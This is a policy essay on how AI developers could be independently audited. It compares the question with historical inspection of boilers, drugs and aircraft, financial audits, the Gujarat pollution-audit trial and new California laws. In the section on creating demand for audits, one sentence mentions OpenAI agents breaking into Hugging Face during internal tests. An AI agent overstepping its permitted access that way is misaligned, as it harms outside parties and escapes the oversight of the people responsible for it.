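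Enforcement has continued despite the cuts. NHTSA opened or upgraded more than 30 investigations after January 2025, across all kinds of vehicles, according to Mondaq. Its investigations were already slow before the cuts. Government auditors sampled 35 investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed the agency's own deadlines, according to Motor1. Even the agency's 120-day target for a preliminary investigation is long enough for a company to update its software many times. European authorities need fewer specialists of their own because technical services, paid by manufacturers, do much of the examination.

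### Earlier deployment or prior approval

If Waymo's figures are roughly right, its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so delaying their use leads to more injuries. Europe has no driverless service of comparable size. RAND researchers argued in 2017 that allowing driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than humans would save more lives over time than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Carmakers and technology companies warned in a 2025 letter that America would lose its lead to China without a national framework, according to Insurance Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025).

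RAND's argument is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it applies only to cars that are safer than human drivers. Cruise was also confident in its cars. Someone has to check whether each company's cars meet that standard before its fleet grows large, and the company's own statistics are poor evidence when the fleet is small and the company has an interest in the answer.

Prior approval can also be very slow, as General Motors found with its exemption petitions. But it is probably not the main reason Europe is behind, since the leading Western developers are American and started near home. Chinese cities require permits at each stage of testing and service, yet Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025. Approving a small fleet first, and letting it grow as inspectors review the results, would keep much of the benefit of early deployment while limiting the harm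 from a bad system. California already does something similar, but it relies heavily on evidence from the companies.

The American and European governments each applied to driverless cars a system they had built for ordinary cars decades earlier. The recency explanation therefore poorly explains the difference in inspection. Waymo has carried the public in cars without drivers since 2020, earlier than any comparable European service, so if recency were the reason, American cars would be better inspected than European ones.

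A shortage of inspectors does not explain the difference either. TÜV SÜD, a technical service for European approvals, audited Waymo when the company asked.

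## How inspection came to boilers, medicines and aircraft

AI is much younger than most of the technologies that governments inspect, so older industries provide a longer record for testing whether inspection develops with time alone. The table shows the delay between the wide use of boilers, medicines and aircraft in the United States and the main federal laws on them. The starting dates are rough estimates because each came into wide use gradually.

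| Technology | Wide use from about | Federal law | Delay | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1820 | 1838: inspection twice a year, with no set test | 18 years | Explosion of the *Moselle*, 151 deaths |
| Steamboat boilers | 1820 | 1852: pressure tests by salaried inspectors | 32 years | A run of explosions |
| Locomotive boilers | 1840 | 1911: federal inspection | 71 years | A speech by President Taft |
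| Medicines | 1850 | 1906: ban on false labels and adulteration | 56 years | Journalists' exposés |
| Medicines | 1850 | 1938: safety review before sale | 88 years | Elixir Sulfanilamide, more than 100 deaths |
| Medicines | 1850 | 1962: proof that a drug works | 112 years | Thalidomide |
| Aircraft | 1919 | 1926: licences and airworthiness inspections | 7 years | Requests from the industry |
| Aircraft | 1919 | 1958: a single aviation safety agency | 39 years | Mid-air collisions, including one over the Grand Canyon |

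How late the 1938 drug law came depends on the starting date. It was very late if we count from the middle of the nineteenth century, when Americans began buying bottled remedies in large numbers. But sulfa drugs, the new medicines behind the disaster that led to the law, had been in wide American use for only about two years.

### The two steamboat laws

Steam boilers sometimes burst, and a single explosion on a crowded boat could kill dozens of people. Congress considered a law after the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824, but the bill failed. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes what followed the next famous disaster, in 1830. The government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the problem, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute's team blew up boilers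 in a quarry as part of the study. In 1832 a House committee drafted a bill that would have required regular pressure tests, but it also failed.

The steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, and within three months the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838). The act required a boiler inspection every six months but did not specify a test. A federal judge appointed inspectors when an owner applied for an inspection, and the owner paid the inspector $5 each time.

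In *Administration and “The Democracy”*, Mashaw (2008) explains why this system of boat inspection failed. The judges who appointed inspectors often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. Captains could choose the inspectors least able to spot their boat's faults, or look for a lenient one in the many districts their boats crossed. Inspectors competed for the fees. The law also threatened negligent crews with prison for manslaughter, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine. New York City's law on hiring software has a similar weakness, because employers choose and pay their own auditors.

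Congress overhauled its steamboat inspection law in August 1852. Under the amended law, inspectors filled each boiler with water once a year and raised the pressure to one and a half times the permitted working pressure, so a boiler meant to run at 110 pounds per square inch had to withstand 165. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split during the test without exploding. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and could board a boat between yearly inspections to look for new faults.

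Owners still paid between $20 and $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat, but the money now went to the Treasury. Inspectors received fixed salaries, could not examine a boat in which they had an interest, and could lose their jobs for taking any other payment. The Act also stopped owners from avoiding a repair order by going to another district.

The service was small. The Act provided for 50 local inspectors and nine supervisors, with salaries totaling $56,300 a year. They inspected 1,122 steamers in 1856, which works out to about $50 in salaries per boat at those rates.

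### Deaths before and after steamboat inspection

The inspectors reported 1,571 deaths on steamboats in the five years before the 1852 law and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. As Mashaw points out, the earlier figure came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. In the late 1850s newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier figure to correct for this would still leave a fall of about 60 per cent.

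Langlois and colleagues used better records and allowed for the growth in traffic. These are averages of their yearly rates for boiler explosions on the western rivers, per 100 million miles travelled by passengers and crew:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1834–1838 | 2.3 | 25.0 |
| 1839–1843 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 1848–1852 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| 1853–1857 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1858–1860 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

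The death rate also fell by two-thirds after the 1838 law, although that law had almost no effective inspection behind it. Boats were already becoming safer as builders improved their boilers and ownership passed to smaller groups, who could supervise crews more closely. A simple comparison of the years before and after would therefore have made the law look like a success.

To separate the laws' effect from this trend, the economists fitted a statistical model that also allowed for the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law, the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower than the other factors predicted. When they gave the model a false starting date of 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared, which makes coincidence less likely.

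But the model has only 36 yearly observations, and other things changed at about the same time. One was the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing to the boiler while a boat was stopped and came into wide use just before 1852. The new law also required an ample supply of water, so it is hard to separate the pump's effect from the inspectors'. The law's advantage also shrank, with the explosion rate rising from less than a quarter of what the economists projected without the law in 1853 to 58 per cent of it by 1860. Inspection probably brought forward some improvements that would have come anyway.

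Pierce (2017) credits the steamboat inspectors with saving thousands of lives, while a review in the Claremont Review of Books calls their success doubtful. If the death rate from explosions had stayed at its 1848–1852 level, about 1,600 more people would have died on the western rivers by 1860. Safety was already improving, so the law prevented only some of those deaths. Pierce's claim can therefore be true only if it includes lives saved in later years, on other waters or in other kinds of accident. The more modest claim that salaried inspectors with a real test prevented hundreds of deaths seems well supported.

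### Medicines and their disasters

Federal inspection of drug makers began with vaccines and serums. In 1901, 13 children in St Louis died after doctors gave them a diphtheria treatment contaminated with tetanus, and the next year Congress required makers of such products to hold a licence and admit inspectors. A wider law followed in 1906, after government chemists and journalists had campaigned for years against fraudulent remedies and filthy food. It punished false labels and impure ingredients, but a company could still sell a new drug without showing that it was safe.

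In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, and the mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling a toxic, untested medicine was not in itself illegal, so federal inspectors could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied it contained alcohol.

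A bill to strengthen the drug law had been before Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

The next major change followed the thalidomide disaster, which the United States mostly avoided. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave pregnant women for nausea, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly asked the American company for better evidence and never approved the drug. But the company had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, and at least 17 American children were born with defects.

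Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices, but his bill was in trouble until the thalidomide disaster became news in July 1962 and made passage politically possible. Congress passed a version that October. It required makers to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked and to get FDA approval before selling it. It also required inspection of drug factories at least every two years. The requirement to prove effectiveness addressed a somewhat different problem from thalidomide's main danger, which was harm to babies.

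The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. Delaying a drug that works does harm patients. But the number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law, and we can't tell from a count of new drugs how many of the missing ones would have helped anyone.

### The industry that asked for inspection

President Wilson proposed in 1919 that the Commerce Department inspect aircraft and license pilots, but Congress did not act, according to ATC History's *FAA History*. Over the next few years, companies tried to build businesses with surplus military planes. The Coolidge Foundation lists public scepticism and a lack of liability insurance among the problems that airlines faced.

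Many aviation leaders believed that aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without federal rules, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that some people opposed such rules because they distrusted government or thought the states should regulate flying. But in 1925 Congress let the Post Office hire private airlines to carry mail, which gave the industry the prospect of steady income. A board appointed by President Coolidge recommended federal safety regulation, and he signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926.

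This request made commercial sense because a crash by one careless operator frightened every company's customers, and a good company could not easily prove that its own planes were safer. Government inspection provided that proof and also imposed costs on careless rivals.

The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the first federal aviation regulator, dates the first official airworthiness inspection to December 7, 1926, less than seven months after the U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926). The inspector tested a Stinson-Detroiter before its delivery to a Canadian airline. The Act provided for the registration of aircraft at their owners' request. Regulations issued that December made licences compulsory for aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce, so aircraft flown only locally could go unlicensed.

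The government had already inspected aircraft for three decades by 1958, so that year's aviation law is a less useful example of inspection arriving late. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Neither plane was defective, but nobody on the ground was responsible for keeping them apart in that airspace. After more collisions in 1958, Congress put air traffic control and safety rules under one agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

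### Insurers as inspectors

Private inspectors often began work before government inspectors did. Fire insurers had backed Underwriters Laboratories (UL) since the 1890s to test electrical equipment. In July 1920, according to UL's *Safety Takes Flight*, an association of aircraft insurers turned to UL because its members had no way to judge the risks of flying. A year later the aircraft insurers agreed unanimously on a mandate for the planes they covered, according to UL Standards & Engagement, and UL issued certificates for a register of aircraft. An owner could refuse inspection but might then have to fly without insurance.

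The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and spent much of its premium income on inspectors. The arrangement worked because an explosion cost the insurer money and could destroy the factory owner's whole building. Many states later accepted insurers' qualified inspectors in place of their own.

Insurers can also respond to danger by withdrawing coverage. Mashaw cites a historian's finding that by 1842 underwriters had stopped covering steamboat losses from boiler explosions. They became more willing to insure steamboats after the government began proper inspections in 1853. Some owners of exempt boats then asked for inspection.

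Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. The steamboat case suggests that the answer matters because an insurer that excludes a loss has little reason to inspect for its causes.

Voluntary inspection also tended to miss the worst risks. According to an article preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, American cities and towns had 157 boiler explosions from 1886 to 1896 and country districts had 1,985, although the cities used far more steam power. Legislators had rejected inspection bills because of the burden on people who used portable boilers on farms and at oil wells. The article complains that those who most needed inspection opposed it most strongly. City factories also had better engineers, so inspection does not explain the whole difference.

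In medicine, doctors did some of the inspecting that insurers did elsewhere. From 1905 a council of the American Medical Association examined drugs, and the association's journal refused advertisements for those that failed. The council's approval mattered to companies that wanted doctors' goodwill. But the council could not stop anyone from selling a drug, and Massengill sold its elixir without approval.

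### The Boeing 737 MAX

A long-established inspection system can still fail. In 1904 a fire on the steamer *General Slocum* killed about 1,000 people in New York. Federal inspectors had approved the ship's rotten life preservers weeks earlier. The United States Commission of Investigation examined the whole Steamboat Inspection Service as well as the ship.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, about 90 years after federal aircraft inspection began. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane might stall, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made the software push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people.

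The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing. Since 2009, selected Boeing employees had checked designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them. Their unit had about 1,500 employees, and the FAA office that supervised it had around 40. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39 per cent of the employees who responded reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

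The FAA lacked information as well as independence. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need.

The FAA responded too slowly even though it had good information. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and after China and the European Union had done so.

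Delegation has a reasonable purpose. Boeing's engineers know its planes better than anyone, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to check every part. American airlines also became extremely safe under this system. But Congress kept pressing for more delegation, most recently in a law signed three weeks before the first crash.

A 2020 law reversed some of this. The FAA must now approve each employee a maker selects for this work, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Makers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must do more of the checking itself when those systems are new. But the employees still work for the maker, and in 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against them. METR's evaluators at Anthropic avoid that problem because Anthropic does not employ them, but they also depend on the company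 for most of their information.

### Whether time brought inspection

The delays in the table range from seven years to more than a century, so a technology's age alone doesn't reliably predict when inspection will begin. Boilers provide the best comparison because steamboats and locomotives used the same basic technology, yet effective federal inspection reached locomotives 59 years later. The Federal Railroad Administration (1999) reports that locomotive owners at first opposed the 1911 inspection law, and that boiler failures fell sharply after it took effect. *Running Out of Steam* (2007) also finds that inspection greatly reduced defects, but at a high cost.

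The most likely reason for the gap is that a locomotive explosion usually killed a few workers, while a steamboat explosion could kill a hundred passengers. Legislators reacted more to spectacular accidents than to overall risk. The rate of steamboat explosions was already falling when Congress passed each law.

Inspectors needed to understand why boilers burst, and time did help with that, as the Franklin Institute's experiments disproved several popular theories. But the House bill of 1832 already included a pressure test, and a Senate committee recommended many of the later law's technical rules in 1840, 12 years before Congress passed the law. Drug reformers also had bills ready before the disasters of 1937 and 1962. In these cases, a lack of political support held up the laws.

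Disasters predict the dates of new laws better than an industry's age does, but they are not enough by themselves. The *Aetna* explosion led to no law, and the 1830 explosion led only to research. Commercial interest best explains why aviation, the newest of the three industries, accepted inspection soonest. Most AI companies have less reason to ask for inspection than the early airlines did, because they have found huge numbers of users without it. Congress's experience with steamboats may partly explain why aviation moved quickly, but lawmakers can now draw on even more experience, which weakens the case that AI inspection has been slow because AI is new.

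The choice of cases biases all of these conclusions. Boilers, medicines and aircraft are famous partly because disasters led to lasting laws, so they make disasters seem more likely to produce such laws than they are, and inspection seem more inevitable. All three cases are also American. A fairer test would start with every dangerous technology of a period and count how many went without compulsory inspection. The count would include household electrical appliances. Americans have used them for more than a century, and most are still sold with a private mark such as UL's and no federal approval.

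## Company accounts and the question of who pays the auditor

Listed companies must have an outside accountant check their accounts every year, and they choose and pay that accountant. This arrangement is called the auditee-pays model, and New York's hiring audits and Europe's notified bodies work in much the same way. Accountants have long worked under it, and its most famous failure led Congress to create a body to inspect auditors.

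### How company audits became compulsory

Many American companies bought audits before any law required them. Railways and manufacturers had sold shares to thousands of people who never saw the business, and those investors wanted someone to check the managers' figures. By 1926 about four-fifths of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange had an auditor. After the crash of 1929, Congress required audited accounts from companies selling new shares to the public. In 1934 Congress let the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require audited accounts every year from listed companies.

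Senators had considered having government auditors check company accounts. At a hearing in 1933, Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, argued that private firms could do it. A senator asked who audited the accountants, and Carter answered, "Our conscience." Congress left audits to private firms, and the profession largely supervised itself for the next 69 years.

### Why an audit is not a guarantee

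An auditor first works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and how large an error would have to be to mislead an investor. Next, the auditor tests the company's controls, for example by checking whether one employee can both approve and make a payment. The auditor then checks the figures by asking banks to confirm balances, counting stock, comparing a sample of sales with invoices, and questioning managers' estimates. Finally, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all important respects.

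That opinion offers "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence but not certainty. Auditors cannot be certain partly because they check samples. If 1 per cent of a company's sales records are false, an auditor who examines *n* records at random has a probability of about 0.99^*n* of missing every false one. That is 55 per cent for 60 records and 5 per cent for 300. Auditors improve their chances by choosing large or unusual items, but managers who know the method can keep false entries small and ordinary.

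Examining the right record doesn't help if the documents behind it are forged. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years, reportedly relying on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly.

Brundage and colleagues conclude from such cases that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They advise AI auditors either to state which kinds of deception they cannot rule out or to obtain unusually deep access, backed by strong penalties for lying. Most AI audits today can do only the first.

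### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was hiding debts and losses in partnerships, some run by its finance chief. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month Andersen took one of its accounting experts, Carl Bass, off Enron matters after the company complained about his objections.

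Enron corrected its accounts in autumn 2001, cutting several years' profits by nearly $600 million, and went bankrupt that December. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

Enron supplied less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. But Enron was the most important client for the partner in charge and the Houston office. A firm's reputation is a weak safeguard if the people doing the audit get most of the benefit from pleasing the client and bear only part of the damage from a failure.

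The law professor John Coffee argued that consulting made this worse by giving managers a quiet way to apply pressure. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to disclose the change, and investors may ask why, but it can cut a consulting contract without telling anyone. Still, studies of other companies found mixed evidence that auditors with large consulting fees did worse work, and $25 million a year for the audit alone would have been a strong reason to please Enron's managers.

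### The inspector of auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still paid for their own audits, but the Act moved the power to hire the auditor and set its fee from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also required the audit firm's lead partner to change every five years.

The Act also ended the profession's self-supervision by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC's control. The board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects samples of the firms' audits and can punish them. A yearly levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, and the SEC must approve both the levy and the budget, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes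 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* puts the 2026 levy at $306 million, of which companies pay $280.3 million. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget* gives a total budget of $362.1 million and a planned year-end staff of 817.

The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. It mostly picks audits that look risky. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

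| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. But for more than two decades, these inspections have been outsiders' only way to learn how often auditors sign opinions without enough evidence. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI auditors.

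The improvement at the four largest firms may be partly an illusion. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the board for 12 years, calculates in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that there was a 1 in 14,000 chance of their combined rate falling from 20 to 8 per cent through random variation. He suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after the firms objected, though he admits that this is speculation. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The calculation also can't rule out that inspectors chose easier audits in 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors still found problems in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined.

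Kramer's suspicion is understandable because the board has lost much of its political protection. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the clause. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. In 2026 the new board proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that in November the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's consent.

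This history suggests that inspection does not simply improve with age. Many companies were audited because investors demanded it, before the law required it. Audits became compulsory because of a crash, and auditors got an outside inspector only after the huge frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. That inspector has since become smaller, with no reduction in the work it supervises.

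### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment affects auditors' honesty comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state required many factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The economists worked with the state regulator on 473 factories for two years. They randomly put about half into a new system with four changes:

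1. The regulator's side assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit, just below it. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories responded by polluting less. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring better people.

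The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much the central pool would have achieved alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, because an auditor who expects to be checked has a reason to be careful no matter who pays. Those measurements also depended on an agreed way to measure smoke. Another evaluator can repeat particular tests of an AI system, but an auditor's judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate is much harder to check.

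### Five ways to pay an AI auditor

Payment by the audited company has advantages. It needs no new tax or public body, it charges the company that creates the risk, and it lets a developer hire specialists suited to its system. The usual safeguard, a ban on fees that depend on the result, is necessary but weak. Even without such a fee, Andersen had a reason to give Enron a favourable opinion, because Enron could hire another auditor the next year. A multi-year contract that the company cannot end early would reduce this pressure more than the ban does, and so would letting someone other than the company's managers choose the auditor.

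A pooled levy would go further. Developers would pay into a fund according to their size, and an independent body would assign auditors and pay them from the fund, as in Gujarat. The American accounting levy is only a partial precedent, since it funds the body that inspects auditors, while companies still pay their own auditors. It does show that government can collect several hundred million dollars a year through a levy.

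Companies will resist such a levy. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) quotes SEC chair Paul Atkins as saying that the accounting levy "functions as a tax". A flat levy would make careful developers subsidise careless ones, while a charge based on each developer's risk would be fairer but harder to calculate. Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable, but AI evaluators differ in expertise. The fund would first have to find those qualified for the particular audit, perhaps only two or three, and then choose among them.

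Insurers could pay for AI audits, as the Hartford company did for boiler inspections. But an insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it covers, up to the policy's limit. An AI disaster could cost far more than any policy would pay, and everyone else would bear the rest.

Government inspectors don't depend on the developer for money, and a law can give them access that no private contract would. But their budgets depend on politicians, as the PCAOB's staff have learned, and public salaries make it hard to hire people AI companies also want. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because governments may lack the necessary expertise and speed.

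Philanthropy can pay for work that nobody else will buy, including methods that every auditor can use. It has already financed much of the field. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to cover two years. AVERI does not perform audits. One of its donors is the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products and would benefit if audits became common. Donors can also lose interest, so a permanent inspection system cannot depend on gifts.

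If a law made audits of frontier developers compulsory, a pooled levy would probably be the best way to pay for them, because auditors would not have to fear losing a client. Without a law, no developer has to contribute, so the practical choice is between company fees and donations. Outside evaluators already rely on a mix of both.

### Who would license AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. They also want an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities such as security. This would help buyers tell a competent evaluator from one selling easy passes. But a licence based on the wrong skills could shut out the small research groups that know the models best and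 favour large accounting firms that are good at paperwork.

California has gone furthest in practice. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea. An earlier version stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back with a different legal protection for companies.

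That protection shrank with each major draft, as the texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. At first, a developer sued over injury or damage could have used certification as a defence. A later draft would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit under the state's standards is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. This is an improvement on the first version, which would have rewarded lenient auditors because a certificate that shields a company from lawsuits is most valuable when it is easy to get.

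California's law does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for designating them. An organisation may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. California has therefore kept the model in which the auditee pays, and this condition on payment is the weakest of the usual safeguards.

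A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that AI companies use to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a client during an audit, and audit firms may not punish employees who report wrongdoing. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The shorter ban restricts auditors less, which helps in a small profession, but it lets them join a company soon after giving it a favourable report.

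Running the register will also cost money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier draft.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws are a "first step" towards requiring more audits. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement. Licensing auditors before requiring audits would mean that some qualified people are available if audits later become mandatory. But few firms will pay to qualify if they expect no customers, and those that do could end up like the FDA's accredited reviewers, most of whom have almost no work.

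The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would use verification organisations nationally. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the draft with proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI by what happens after a bad result. The federal draft would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic wants government to be able to block one, while OpenAI would give government only an advisory role. Fathom has an obvious interest in promoting its own idea, but it is right that these differences matter. An auditor whose warning can stop a release will face much more pressure from the developer, so stronger consequences strengthen the case against letting the developer control the auditor's pay.

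Auditors need some legal protection. Testing whether a company notices misuse spread over several accounts may mean breaking its terms of service, and the company could sue or ban the testers. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Complete immunity would go too far. Accounting firms have a reason to be thorough because investors can sue them for careless work. Capping damages for careful AI auditors, but not for those who knowingly sign a false report, would keep some of that incentive without bankrupting small evaluators.

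### What could create demand without a mandate

Large buyers can require audits even if the law does not. The American government already does this for cloud computing. Under FedRAMP, a programme begun in 2011, a company generally needs a security assessment from an accredited outside firm before federal agencies use its service. Brundage and colleagues want similar conditions for frontier AI, especially in health and defence. This could work quickly because the government can change its contracts more easily than Congress can pass a law. But it would favour large developers that can spread the cost over many sales, and a developer that does not want government business could ignore it.

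Insurance could reach more companies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A business whose ordinary policy excludes AI has to carry the risk itself or buy separate cover, and a specialist insurer can demand an audit before selling it. Exclusions alone do not lead to audits, because a business can choose to go without cover, as the steamboat owners' experience showed. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring AI companies that sell to governments to hold explicit cover for AI risks.

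The AI Underwriting Company has tried to build the inspection into the product. Its AIUC-1 certificate sets requirements for AI agents and includes technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the company and the American accountants' institute now offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, an established examination of how well a technology company protects customers' data. Testers repeat the AI tests every quarter. No law requires SOC 2, but many businesses refuse to buy software from a company that lacks it, so offering the two together lets AIUC-1 reach customers through the existing demand for SOC 2.

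Desai, whose firm sells this kind of assurance, argues that better methods will not help unless the assessors are also competent and independent. The AI Underwriting Company deserves the same scrutiny because it writes the standard and gains customers when more companies pass, although it loses money if it insures a dangerous product. If it published how many applicants fail, outsiders could better judge which incentive is stronger.

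Customers and insurers will mostly ask about the products they use or cover. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in internal tests, so a certificate for a finished product might never have covered them. Shareholders have a broader interest, because a disaster inside the company could destroy the value of their investment. Kahn reports that Brundage thinks a developer that goes public without audits could face lawsuits if an AI failure later makes the share price collapse. Anthropic's planned share sale may show whether investors will ask for AI audits as they once asked for audited accounts.

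## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

In two American industries, government staff inspect companies themselves and stay with the same company for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners in the offices of the largest ones. Anthropic compares its METR team to these examiners.

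### How the nuclear programme began

NRC inspectors used to travel to plants from five regional offices. *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time on site. In June 1974 the government began a trial in which two inspectors moved close enough to four reactor sites to cover them all. The commissioners approved the idea in 1977, and the first 20 resident inspectors started work in 1978.

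In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident made the programme more urgent but also took up inspectors' time. The NRC had 40 residents in place that September, nine short of its goal. By 1981 it had residents at every operating plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

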